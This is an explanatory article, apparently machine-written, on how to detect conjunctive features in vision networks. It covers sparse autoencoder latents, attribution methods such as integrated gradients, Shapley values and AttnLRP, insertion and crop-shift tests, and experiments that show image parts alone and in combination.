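# Conjunctive features in vision models and how to detect them

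## What it means for a feature to need several parts

A feature, meaning a quantity inside a vision network, is conjunctive if it responds strongly only when two or more parts of the image are present at once. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe one they label "roaring face", which by their account responds when eyes and a nose appear together, not merely when there is an open mouth.

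A feature is any quantity inside a network that varies with something in the image. A part is a piece of the image that an experimenter can show or remove separately, such as an eye, a nose or a wheel. Calling a feature conjunctive means claiming that it needs several parts. This claim is easy to get wrong because eyes, noses and mouths nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs.

### Networks, units and directions

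Most vision networks follow one of two designs. A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers made of units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The same weights are applied across the whole image, so a unit that responds to a curve does so wherever the curve lies. Units in later layers draw on wider areas and respond to more complex patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and found, among others, a car unit that draws on window features at the top of the area it covers and wheel features at the bottom.

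The newer design, the vision transformer, comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images cut into square patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 yields 256 tokens. It then adds information about position and puts an extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others, and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. The final answer comes from the class token. For a picture of a cat, the example in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), that token should by then have gathered information from the patches with the head, the tail and the whiskers. After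 a few layers of mixing, a number read at one patch can depend on parts anywhere in the image, so the patch where a feature is most active need not contain the evidence for it.

The simplest feature to study is a single unit, but single units often respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of units, and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reading along one direction therefore also picks up some of any overlapping feature active on the same image.

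A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that searches for such directions. It takes the activations h at some point in the vision network, computes a much longer list of numbers z, and tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + a),  ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, and a and c are learned biases. The entries of z are the latents, and each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many latents active at once. This is meant to make each latent stand for one thing a person can name. Shi and colleagues caution that the network may not use a feature even if it fits a verbal description well, and that on several common evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score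 close to fully trained ones.

### Four ways to respond to two parts

v(S) is the activation of a feature when the image shows only the parts in the set S and something neutral covers the rest. The notation comes from work on whole networks. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) uses it for a network's output when every region outside S is masked. With two parts, such as eyes and a nose, there are four images to try and four simple rules a feature might follow.

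| Response rule | Neither part: v(∅) | Eyes only: v({eyes}) | Nose only: v({nose}) | Both: v({eyes, nose}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cue (eyes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single-cue feature responds to only one of two parts. A disjunctive feature responds to either part alone, and adding the other does not increase its response. An additive feature's response to both parts together is the sum of its responses to each alone. A conjunctive feature barely responds unless both parts are present.

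The last column is the same in every row, so we cannot tell the rules apart using images that contain both parts, however many we use. This is why looking at the photographs that activate a feature most strongly, the usual way to work out what it stands for, does not show which rule it follows. The rules differ only in how the feature responds to incomplete images, which are rare among natural photographs.

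v(∅) is rarely zero, since a grey or blurred image still produces some activation, so all the comparisons should use the rise above v(∅). Suppose a feature has v(∅) = 0.4 and reaches 0.5 for the eyes, 0.5 for the nose and 1.4 for the pair. The raw values for the single parts look substantial, but the feature is close to conjunctive because each part alone raises the activation by only 0.1, while the pair raises it by 1.0.

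### How one unit computes "both"

A single ordinary ReLU unit can produce the conjunctive row. Let x₁ be 1 when the eyes are present and 0 when they are absent, and let x₂ do the same for the nose. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, the unit's output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). The sum inside the ReLU is −1.5 with neither part and −0.5 with one, so the output is 0 in either case. With both parts, the output is 0.5. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a bias of −1, which makes the output for the pair exactly 1 but leaves no margin. An eye signal of 1.2 would then produce an output of 0.2 even without a nose.

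The −1.5 version also has a limited margin. If large or unusually sharp eyes raise x₁ to 2, the eyes alone produce the same output of 0.5 as the pair. The unit adds up evidence and applies a threshold, so it behaves like a logical "and" only if no single part is strong enough to cross the threshold alone. A test that shows each part at one size and one contrast can miss cases where a single part is enough.

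Using one unit for each pair also requires many units, since a hundred parts make 4,950 pairs. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can represent all the pairs with far fewer units, provided that only a few inputs are active at a time. Each unit activates when at least two inputs from a random group are active, and the average over all units whose groups contain both eyes and nose recovers "eyes and nose" with little error. The pair is represented as a direction across many units, none of which detects it cleanly alone. Their proof concerns on/off inputs and very wide layers, so it does not establish that trained vision models work this way, but it is a good reason to test directions as well as units.

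### A matter of degree

The bias also shows why the four rules are better understood as reference points on a continuous scale than as separate categories. Suppose both weights stay at 1 and the bias b falls from 0 to −1. One part alone gives 1 + b and the pair gives 2 + b, so the pair exceeds the sum of the single responses by −b. At b = 0 this excess is zero and the unit is additive. At b = −0.5 each part gives 0.5 and the pair gives 1.5, so the excess is a third of the joint response. At b = −1 each part gives 0 and the pair gives 1, so the excess is the entire response. Nothing in the network determines where on this scale a unit stops being "additive" and becomes "conjunctive", so reporting the four activations is more useful than reporting only the label.

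*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network in which masking any input in a unit's receptive field sets that unit to zero, so the unit needs every input. Units in ordinary networks behave differently. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared recordings from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, with units of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using images of objects shown singly and in vertically arranged pairs. The cortical neurons responded to a pair with roughly the average of their responses to the two objects alone. In AlexNet's second-last layer, responses varied more and were mostly above the average, and across the layers the typical response fell between the average and the sum. A conjunctive unit would respond well above the sum, so the typical unit in this experiment was not conjunctive.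 The experiment used whole objects, though, and responses to the parts of a single face could differ.

### What passes for conjunction

Polysemantic units are the easiest to mistake for conjunctive features, because they are described with lists. "Cat faces, car fronts, cat legs" reads like a set of requirements, but any one of these is enough to activate the unit, so the unit is disjunctive. Olah and colleagues trace a simpler case in InceptionV1, which detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then merges them into units that respond to both. The merged units are disjunctive over the two directions, though each pathway before them may well combine eyes, snout and fur. A feature can therefore be disjunctive over one set of parts and conjunctive over another, so calling it either one is unclear unless the parts are named.

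Co-occurrence in the data is harder to rule out. A feature that responds only to eyes will be active on nearly every photograph that contains a nose, so its correlation with noses doesn't show that they contribute to it. SAEs add to the problem through their training objective. If red things in the training set are often triangles, one latent for "red triangle" can reconstruct the activations as accurately as separate latents for "red" and "triangle", with a lower sparsity penalty. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026) both list this as a known failing of SAEs. Because such a latent has its own bias and ReLU, it can do the thresholding itself. It could therefore pass a test with the parts shown alone and together even if the vision network represents "red" and "triangle" as two separate directions.

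How often this happens is less certain than the argument for it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a co-author conceded that the features in the first artificial dataset were not the intended ones, so the autoencoder had not really learned composed features there.

A related effect has firmer experimental support. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, more general one, the SAE activated one latent instead of two, so that the specific latent represented both features and the general latent stayed inactive. Adding the specific feature to an input can therefore turn the general latent off, which none of the four rules allows. *Beyond a Bag of Features*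 (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models, where putting an adjective before a noun ("yellow shovel") turns off some of the latents that the noun activates by itself. In vision models, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) finds latents whose activation maps have holes inside the object they are supposed to cover. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a partner part is missing from the image.

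A feature could require eyes and a nose without requiring a particular configuration, or spatial arrangement, of those parts. Olah and colleagues remark that InceptionV1 could have built its dog-head units to respond to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and were somewhat surprised that it had not. The table cannot show whether a feature depends on configuration, because an experimenter who uncovers the eyes and nose normally leaves them in their proper places. Testing this requires images with the parts moved around.

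Networks may be better at representing which parts are present than how those parts are arranged. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowing which properties a scene contains from knowing which of them belong to the same object. A red square with a blue circle has the same list of properties as a blue square with a red circle. In the vision transformers they examined, the class token held less than half of the information about which properties belong together, while the full set of patch tokens held nearly all of it. So two parts that together activate a feature read from the class token may belong to different objects.

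Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, found that the hazard scores of two models that answer questions about images depended more on whether a worker was present than on how close the worker was to an excavator. The study used 355 pairs of construction scenes, each with the worker near the excavator in one scene and far from it in the other, along with versions with the worker removed. Both models usually gave the near scene the higher hazard score, but they also classed 74% and 100% of the far scenes as hazardous. The worker's presence affected the score 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the distance did. These scores come from whole models, and a single feature inside them could be more or less sensitive to distance.

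### When the label names only one part

Suppose someone sees a wide-open mouth in each of the photographs that most activate the "roaring face" feature, and labels the feature "open mouth". If 90 of every 100 photographs with an open mouth also show eyes and a nose, the label will correctly predict activation about 90 times, and most people would accept it. The other ten are close-ups of teeth, masked faces and cropped images, and anyone who uses the feature to find open mouths will miss them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that recent work emphasizes backing such labels with controlled interventions as well as top-activating images.

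Both lowering and raising this latent can have unintended effects. An engineer who wants a model to disregard open mouths might set the latent to zero. This does nothing on a close-up of a mouth, where the latent was already zero, and on an ordinary face it removes something that depended on the eyes and nose. Raising the latent on an image with only a mouth adds a direction that normally accompanies most of a face, so later layers receive a signal that the image does not support. Correct labels for each latent would not solve every problem. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make the effects of several latents reinforce or suppress one another, so editing two together may do something that neither edit does alone.

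## Finding which image regions drive a feature

To test whether a feature needs several parts, researchers need some idea of what those parts are. They usually begin by collecting the images that activate the feature most strongly and marking the patch in each one where the activation peaks. *D-Scope* (2026) does this for transformers that generate images. For every latent and every image, it finds the token with the largest activation, cuts out the patch around that token's position, and treats the collected patches as the visual evidence for the latent.

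This is a reasonable shortcut for a unit early in a convolutional network, which can only respond to a small area around its own position. It is less reliable in a vision transformer, where self-attention mixes information across patches.

### Peaks away from the evidence

Most of the latents Han and colleagues looked at were localized, meaning they peaked on the thing they seemed to represent. The latents they named "Human Face" and "Frown Face", for example, peaked on faces. Other latents had peaks scattered over unrelated patches. One of these, "Despair", peaked on a patch of background floor in a picture that also contained spilled pills. Someone who looked only at the peaks would see floors and walls and couldn't tell what the latent represented.

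In their longer follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) add a latent called "Yawning animal", whose activation also spreads over distant regions. They point out that latents read from the class token have no peak to inspect, because that token doesn't correspond to any patch. The top images can show which pictures such a latent responds to, but not which regions matter.

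### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues call their solution Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). It starts from the activation and works backwards. The target is z_k(I), the activation of latent k on image I at the token where it peaks. An attribution method divides this number among the input patches, going back first through the SAE's encoder and then through the layers of the transformer. If A(p | z_k, I) is the score that patch p receives, the effective receptive field is the whole map of scores:

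ERF_k(I) = {(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I}

A person then names the latent based on the high-scoring patches. For the "Despair" latent, those patches show the pills.

The result depends on the attribution method, and Han and colleagues compared four. The simplest uses gradients, which measure how much the latent would change if a patch changed slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where this fails. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at an input of x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit. The second method, integrated gradients, was proposed in the same paper and averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The third, KernelSHAP, masks many sets of regions and estimates from the results how much each region contributes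 on average.

The fourth method, AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the activation as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. Where a unit adds up weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to its weight times its value. Attention also multiplies quantities together and uses the softmax function to turn raw scores into weights that sum to one. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors and replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around its current input. Achtibat and colleagues also use a different rule for the linear layers of vision transformers, because they found the attributions there especially noisy.

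All the experiments used the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions. Han and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE for each of its layers on 5 × 10⁸ patches from the ImageNet-1K training images. This SAE variant learns to reconstruct the activations at several levels of detail.

### Checking the map by inserting patches

An attribution map could be wrong, so the last step of CaFE is an insertion test. It starts with a blank image, adds patches of the original in order of their attribution scores, and records the latent's activation after each addition. A good ranking restores the activation quickly, which gives a large area under the activation curve. For comparison, Han and colleagues also inserted patches in order of the latent's activation at each patch, which is the ranking the usual procedure uses.

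Attribution outperformed the activation peak across the layers, with a modest gain even for localized latents. AttnLRP did best among the four methods, and in the follow-up, Kim and colleagues report that integrated gradients performed nearly as well. These results are good evidence that the peak is a poor guide to what drives a latent. For non-localized latents, though, the peak is easy to outperform, since they are studied precisely because their peaks seem to lie in the wrong place.

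The test also misses information needed to identify a conjunction, because it adds image regions in only one order. Suppose the evidence for a latent consists of eyes and a nose, and the eyes are added first. The test then measures v(∅), v({eyes}) and v({eyes, nose}), but never v({nose}). A conjunctive latent would give 0, 0, 1 and an additive one 0, 0.5, 1, but a latent that needs only the nose would also give 0, 0, 1 if the attribution method had ranked the eyes first by mistake. The shape of a single curve is therefore only a partial clue, and averaging the area under the curve over many images and latents removes it. Conjunctive latents also look badly explained, however good the ranking is, because their curves stay flat until the last required part is added.

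A method can score well on insertion tests and still misestimate the effect of removing one part. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that passes no relevance through the attention weights. CP-LRP did worse on insertion and deletion tests, but on two sets of film reviews its scores agreed better with leave-one-out, which removes each input in turn and measures the drop in the output. The experiment used a language model, so the ordering could differ for images. Still, the drop on removal is the more relevant measure when the question is whether a feature needs several parts together.

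The blank background also makes the result harder to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a network's output may change on an altered image simply because the image is unlike anything in the training data. A few patches on a blank background look very different from a photograph, so a latent may stay inactive on them either because a part it needs is missing or because the image is unusual.

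### How many latents are non-localized

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and flagged those whose peaks did not match their effective receptive fields. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were active only at the class token. The flagged share then rose to a maximum of about 14% at layer 22 of 24. One would expect this pattern if each layer of self-attention mixes in a little more context.

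The exact percentage is less reliable. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is subjective, and a share of 14% in a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The sample may also not be typical, since in one common type of Matryoshka SAE the first latents in the list must reconstruct the activations without the others and so tend to be the most general. The 14% is also not an estimate of how many latents are conjunctive, because a latent can respond to one part of an image and peak somewhere else, which makes it both non-localized and single-cue.

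### What the named latents respond to

In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Han and colleagues use the "roaring face" claim as an example of the context dependencies that attribution can uncover, but they do not report measuring the latent's response to the eyes alone or the nose alone. The follow-up revisits three of their other examples and describes them differently.

| Latent | Han and colleagues (2025) | Kim and colleagues (2026) |
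|---|---|---|
| "Despair" | Activates only when spilled pills occur with a frowning face | The spilled pills drive the activation |
| "Three" | An example of a highly abstract, often compositional concept | Cardinality: the map marks three round objects, two dogs and a person, or a digit 3 on a ball |
| "Knight in armour" | Another example of such a concept | A specialized detector for the metallic textures and patterns of armour |

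The change matters most for "Despair", which is conjunctive according to the first description but responds to a single cue if the pills alone are enough to activate it. Kim and colleagues don't withdraw the earlier claim, but they don't use the frowning face in their account.

The interpretation of the "knight in armour" latent has also shifted toward something simpler, metal plates. A latent that detects metal plates can activate without a knight, a helmet or any particular arrangement of the two, although armour texture could itself be a combination of simpler parts.

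The "three" latent is the most interesting case and the hardest to interpret. It responds to a ball with a 3 printed on it as well as to groups of three objects, so it appears to be disjunctive over groups and digits. Any conjunction would be within the groups, where the latent might need all three members. The maps can't establish this, because a latent that responds to any small group would highlight the same dogs and the same person. Testing it on pictures with two and four of the same objects would help to distinguish these possibilities. The word "three" could appear in a caption for all of these images, which may be why a model trained on captions treats them alike.

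The follow-up is also more careful about method. It keeps the initials but changes the name to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, dropping the word "causal". Kim and colleagues describe insertion as a proxy for whether the marked patches are sufficient, say they don't claim formal causal identification, and list intervention tests as future work. This is also a fairer description of what the 2025 experiments showed. The follow-up also links concepts in different layers into a graph, which is relevant to where a network computes a combination.

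### Screening latents by shifting the crop

Inspecting maps by hand is impractical for an SAE with tens of thousands of latents. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) proposes the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), which automatically measures how far a latent's activation map moves when its surroundings change slightly.

The procedure takes an image one patch wider and taller than the model's input and cuts two crops from it, the second shifted one patch right and one patch down. For a model with a 16 by 16 grid of patches, the crops share 15 by 15 patches with identical pixels. For a shared patch, the only differences between the crops are its position in the grid and the thin strip of image at the edges that each crop doesn't share with the other.

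Both crops go through the model and the SAE, which gives two maps of the latent's activation over the shared region. The procedure rescales each map to sum to 1 and computes the earth mover's distance (EMD) between them, which is the least total work needed to turn one map into the other, counting work as the amount moved times the distance. It divides this by the diagonal of the shared region and averages over the five images that activate the latent most:

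CDS = (1/5) Σₘ EMD(M₁⁽ᵐ⁾, M₂⁽ᵐ⁾) / D,  D = 15√2 ≈ 21.2

M₁⁽ᵐ⁾ and M₂⁽ᵐ⁾ are the rescaled maps for image m. If all the activation stays on the same piece of the image, the score is 0. If it is all on one patch and moves five patches sideways in every image, the score is 5/21.2, or about 0.24.

Ro and colleagues applied this to the final layer of three CLIP models. Most latents had low scores, but the distribution also had separate peaks at higher values, and they placed a threshold between the main peak and the others. In CLIP ViT-L/14, 4,881 of 32,768 latents (about 15%) exceeded the threshold of 0.20. This is close to the hand count of 14% at layer 22, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two studies used different SAEs, layers and criteria. In the other two models, about 30% of latents exceeded the thresholds, which were 0.14 and 0.13.

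The high-scoring latents are closely linked to outlier tokens, a small number of patch tokens with unusually large activations. According to earlier work that Ro and colleagues review, these tokens tend to appear on plain background, lose much of the detail of their own patch and hold information about the whole image. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the high-scoring latents had an average activation of 171.6 on outlier tokens and 2.7 on the others, while the low-scoring latents averaged 25.4 and 52.4. Outlier tokens also moved unpredictably between the two crops. These findings may explain why "Despair" peaked on the floor. That patch may have been an outlier token, where the model happened to keep a summary of the scene.

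Some evidence suggests that the score separates local from global information. Removing the low-scoring latents from CLIP ViT-L/14 lowered its result on a standard measure of labelling each pixel in a scene from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the high-scoring ones lowered it only to 26.4. The effect on classifying whole images was less clear. In the version of the model that takes larger images, removing either group improved accuracy. Ro and colleagues found a similar division of scores in three other families of vision transformers.

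A high score still doesn't indicate a conjunction. A latent that responds to pills alone would score highly if the model stored its activation on an outlier token that moved with the crop. Conversely, a latent that requires both eyes and a nose would score near zero if its activation always appeared on the nose. The one-patch shift rarely removes a part from view, so the test almost never measures how the latent responds to an incomplete set of parts. Rescaling the maps also discards their overall strength, so the score would be exactly 0 if the second crop halved the activation at every patch, which is the kind of change a missing part might cause.

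The score is more useful for judging whether the location of a latent's peak activation can be trusted. When the score is high, the peak is an unreliable guide to which image regions drive the latent, and attribution is a better way to find them. A low score makes the peak somewhat more trustworthy, but the patch beneath it may still not be enough to activate the latent on its own.

### Why attribution cannot reveal a joint requirement

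An effective receptive field that covers both eyes and nose doesn't show that the feature needs both. For example, let x and y be 1 when the eyes and the nose, respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. The conjunctive feature f = xy and the additive feature f = (x + y)/2 both equal 1 when both parts are present and 0 when neither is.

Integrated gradients assign to x the quantity

IG_x = (x − x′) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x) dα

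where x′ is the baseline value and the integral runs along the straight line from the baseline, here (0, 0), to the input, (1, 1). At the point (α, α) on this line, the gradient of xy with respect to x is α, and its average over the line is 0.5. For (x + y)/2 the gradient is 0.5 everywhere. So x gets 0.5 under both rules, and so does y.

Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, give the same answer through a different calculation. As *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains, the method adds the parts one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages that credit over all possible orders. With f = xy, the eyes add 0 when they come first and 1 when second, for an average of 0.5. With the additive rule, they add 0.5 in either position.

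The equal split follows from two properties of these methods, completeness and symmetry. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Symmetry requires two inputs with the same role and the same values to receive the same score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both among the properties of integrated gradients, provided that the function is smooth enough along the line from the baseline to the input. Any rule that treats the two parts alike and rises from 0 to 1, including the disjunctive rule, must therefore give each part a score of 0.5.

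| Response rule | Formula | Integrated gradients for x and y | Shapley values for x and y | Drop when x or y is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cue | x | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Disjunctive | x + y − xy | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 or 0 |
| Additive | (x + y)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.5 |
| Conjunctive | xy | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 or 1 |

The argument extends to parts of unequal importance, so any attribution map could have come from an additive feature. Suppose a map gives the patches scores a₁, a₂ and so on, and let xᵢ be 1 when patch i is present and 0 when it is absent. The additive feature a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … has exactly this map under both methods. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that several other common methods, including removing each input in turn, also reproduce the Shapley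 values of a linear function when the baseline is zero.

AttnLRP has the same limitation, despite its success in the insertion tests. Its multiplication rule splits the relevance of xy equally, again giving 0.5 and 0.5. With three factors, the scores also depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Leave-one-out gives each factor a score of 24, because removing any one of them reduces the output to zero.

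An attribution map can't show that a feature needs two patches together, because it has one number per patch and none for pairs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that Shapley values divide the value of each interaction equally among its members. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the three variables are independent, have a mean of zero and all equal 1 in the case being explained. All three receive equal scores, although changing X₂ or X₃ affects the output twice as much as changing X₁. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes more broadly that these values are of limited use for models that aren't additive. This seems too harsh for finding relevant regions, since a region with a substantial score is at least worth testing, but it is right for deciding how the regions combine.

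Attribution can also miss a part that the feature requires. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which behaves like a conjunction because its output is zero if either input is zero. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. In an image with faint eyes and a prominent nose, integrated gradients could therefore make a feature that needs both appear to respond to the eyes alone. Because a required part can get a low score, the score is a weak reason to leave that part out of later tests.

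The last column of the table does distinguish the four rules, because it is based on the feature's response to incomplete images. With two parts, removing the nose is the same as showing only the eyes. KernelSHAP also runs the network on incomplete images, but it averages the results into one score per region. The combination tests rely on keeping the responses separate.

The "despair" feature is an example of what those tests would have to settle. Han and colleagues write that it needs both spilled pills and a frowning face, but they report no test of either alone. A map that marks both regions would look the same whether the feature needs both or each contributes half of the activation, and photographs meant to illustrate despair may often contain both. Their claim is a reasonable hypothesis, as is the one about "roaring face", and attribution has identified the parts to test. For a photograph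 of spilled pills with nobody in it, the 2025 description predicts almost no activation, while the 2026 description, read literally, predicts strong activation.

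## Presenting the parts alone and in combination

The most direct test for a conjunction is to make one image for every subset of the candidate parts, which takes 2ⁿ images for n parts, and record the feature's activation on each. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this design to the outputs of whole classifiers, illustrating it with a bird's forehead, eyes and beak. The design works equally well for a unit or a latent inside a network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats SAE latents as a source of hypotheses for controlled experiments, and "this latent needs both eyes and a nose" is a hypothesis of that kind.

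### The procedure

1. Name the candidate parts before seeing any test results. Include the high-scoring regions of the attribution maps and anything that the feature's current label mentions.
2. Outline each part in every source image.
3. For each subset S, make an image that shows the parts in S and covers the others with a fill-in, such as grey, blur or generated background.
4. Run the image through the network (and the SAE, if the feature is a latent) and record v(S).
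5. Repeat with many source images and at least two kinds of fill-in.
6. Run control images to check that the editing itself isn't responsible for the result.

Han and colleagues report no test of this kind for the "roaring face" latent, so the activations below are invented. E stands for the eyes, N for the nose and M for the open mouth.

| Parts shown | None | E | N | M | EN | EM | NM | ENM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
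| Activation (invented) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

This latent activates strongly only when the eyes and nose appear together. Without the mouth, they produce an activation of 2.4, which is 80% of the 3.0 produced by the complete face. The eyes alone and the nose alone produce very little, and hiding either one on the complete face lowers the activation to 0.6 or less. The open mouth alone produces a tenth of the full activation, and it adds a little when the eyes and nose are present. "Open mouth" would therefore be a bad label for this latent. "Roaring face" is closer, but it suggests that the mouth has to be visible.

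Occlusion, an older test that needs less computation, is leave-one-out applied to image regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that it covers only one combination per region, which is everything except that region. In the example, occlusion would give only the values for EN, EM, NM and ENM. These show that the complete face needs its eyes and nose, but they don't include the value for the mouth alone, which matters most for the label "open mouth".

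Testing every subset takes little compute when there are few parts. With 50 source images, three parts take 400 runs of the network for each fill-in, while ten parts take 51,200. Outlining the parts and generating backgrounds usually take more time than the runs, so it makes sense to start with three to five parts.

Researchers should keep the results for each source image as well as the averages. Suppose a feature responds only to the eyes in half the images and only to the nose in the other half, with a strength of 1 each time. The averages are then 0.5 for the eyes, 0.5 for the nose and 1 for both, which looks as if the feature adds the two parts together, although it responds to only one of them in any single image. The images should also vary in pose, lighting and background, because the strongest examples of a feature are often near-copies of one another.

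### Deciding what counts as a part

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem of outlining parts by using artificial birds. Its 50 species combine five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail) on a neutral body. The software can draw each bird with any of the 32 subsets of these parts, leaving no holes in the image to fill. The parts are as small as possible while still having ordinary names and attaching to the body, so removing one never leaves another floating.

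Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so the network has already been trained on images like the incomplete birds used in testing. But this may change which features the network learns. The researchers counted every species compatible with the remaining parts as correct, which rewards the network for using each part when the others are absent and could discourage conjunctive features. The design is best for checking that a test works, and its results don't directly apply to a network trained on photographs.

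For photographs, outlining the parts by hand is the most accurate method and the slowest. A segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically, can process thousands of images, but someone has to check that it finds the eyes of a lion or a cartoon as reliably as those of a person. Superpixels, small regions of similar colour, need no labels but don't follow the boundaries between parts, so a pupil and the white around it may fall in separate regions.

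Patches match the way a vision transformer divides the image, but they fit parts poorly. On a grid of 14-pixel patches, a box of 40 by 20 pixels around an eye touches between 6 and 12 patches, depending on where it falls. Twelve patches cover about three times the area of the box, so hiding them all could also remove the eyebrow and the bridge of the nose.

If the region outlined for a part is too small, it can miss much of the evidence for that part, and the feature may stay active on the image that supposedly lacks it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* blurred the patch where each of eight latents peaked, which lowered their activation by 0.310 on average. Blurring the surrounding 3 by 3 block of patches lowered it by 1.578.

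Grouping parts, such as treating both eyes as one, keeps the number of images down, but then the test can't reveal that one eye is enough. If a grouped pair turns out to matter, a follow-up test can split it.

### Which activation to record

A unit at a fixed position gives one number per image, but a latent in a vision transformer can be active at every patch. The 2ⁿ images therefore produce 2ⁿ maps, and the researcher has to reduce each map to one value.

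The usual choice is to take the maximum activation over patches. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses it to get one value per latent for a whole image. The maximum is useful for latents whose peaks change position, but it can also pick up a response to something irrelevant, such as the edge of a grey box.

Chiaburu and colleagues use the mean over patches for a different purpose, to choose the images that most activate a latent. The mean is less sensitive to one odd patch, but it dilutes local responses. If a latent's activation is 3.0 on one of 256 patches and zero on the rest, its mean is about 0.012, and a faint response across the background could easily exceed that.

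Recording the activation at one fixed patch, usually the one where the complete image peaks, makes the subsets easy to compare but favours a conjunctive result. Suppose the complete face peaks at patch 100, while the eyes alone produce 2.0 at patch 40 and 0.2 at patch 100. Reading only patch 100 would suggest that the eyes have almost no effect, even though the maximum across patches would show that they nearly activate the latent by themselves.

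An SAE trained on the class token gives only one value per image to record. For other latents, it is sensible to record both the maximum activation across patches and the activation at the fixed patch, and to look at the activation maps when the two values disagree.

The latent's value before the ReLU is also worth saving, because it shows whether the latent's threshold produces the conjunction. If each part raises that value by the same amount with or without the other, the threshold produces it. If the value jumps only when both parts are present, the vision network has already combined them, because the SAE is linear up to the ReLU.

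### Removing parts or adding them

Researchers can make the images either by hiding parts of a photograph or by adding parts to a neutral background. Both methods can use the same eyes and nose, but they test the feature in different surroundings.

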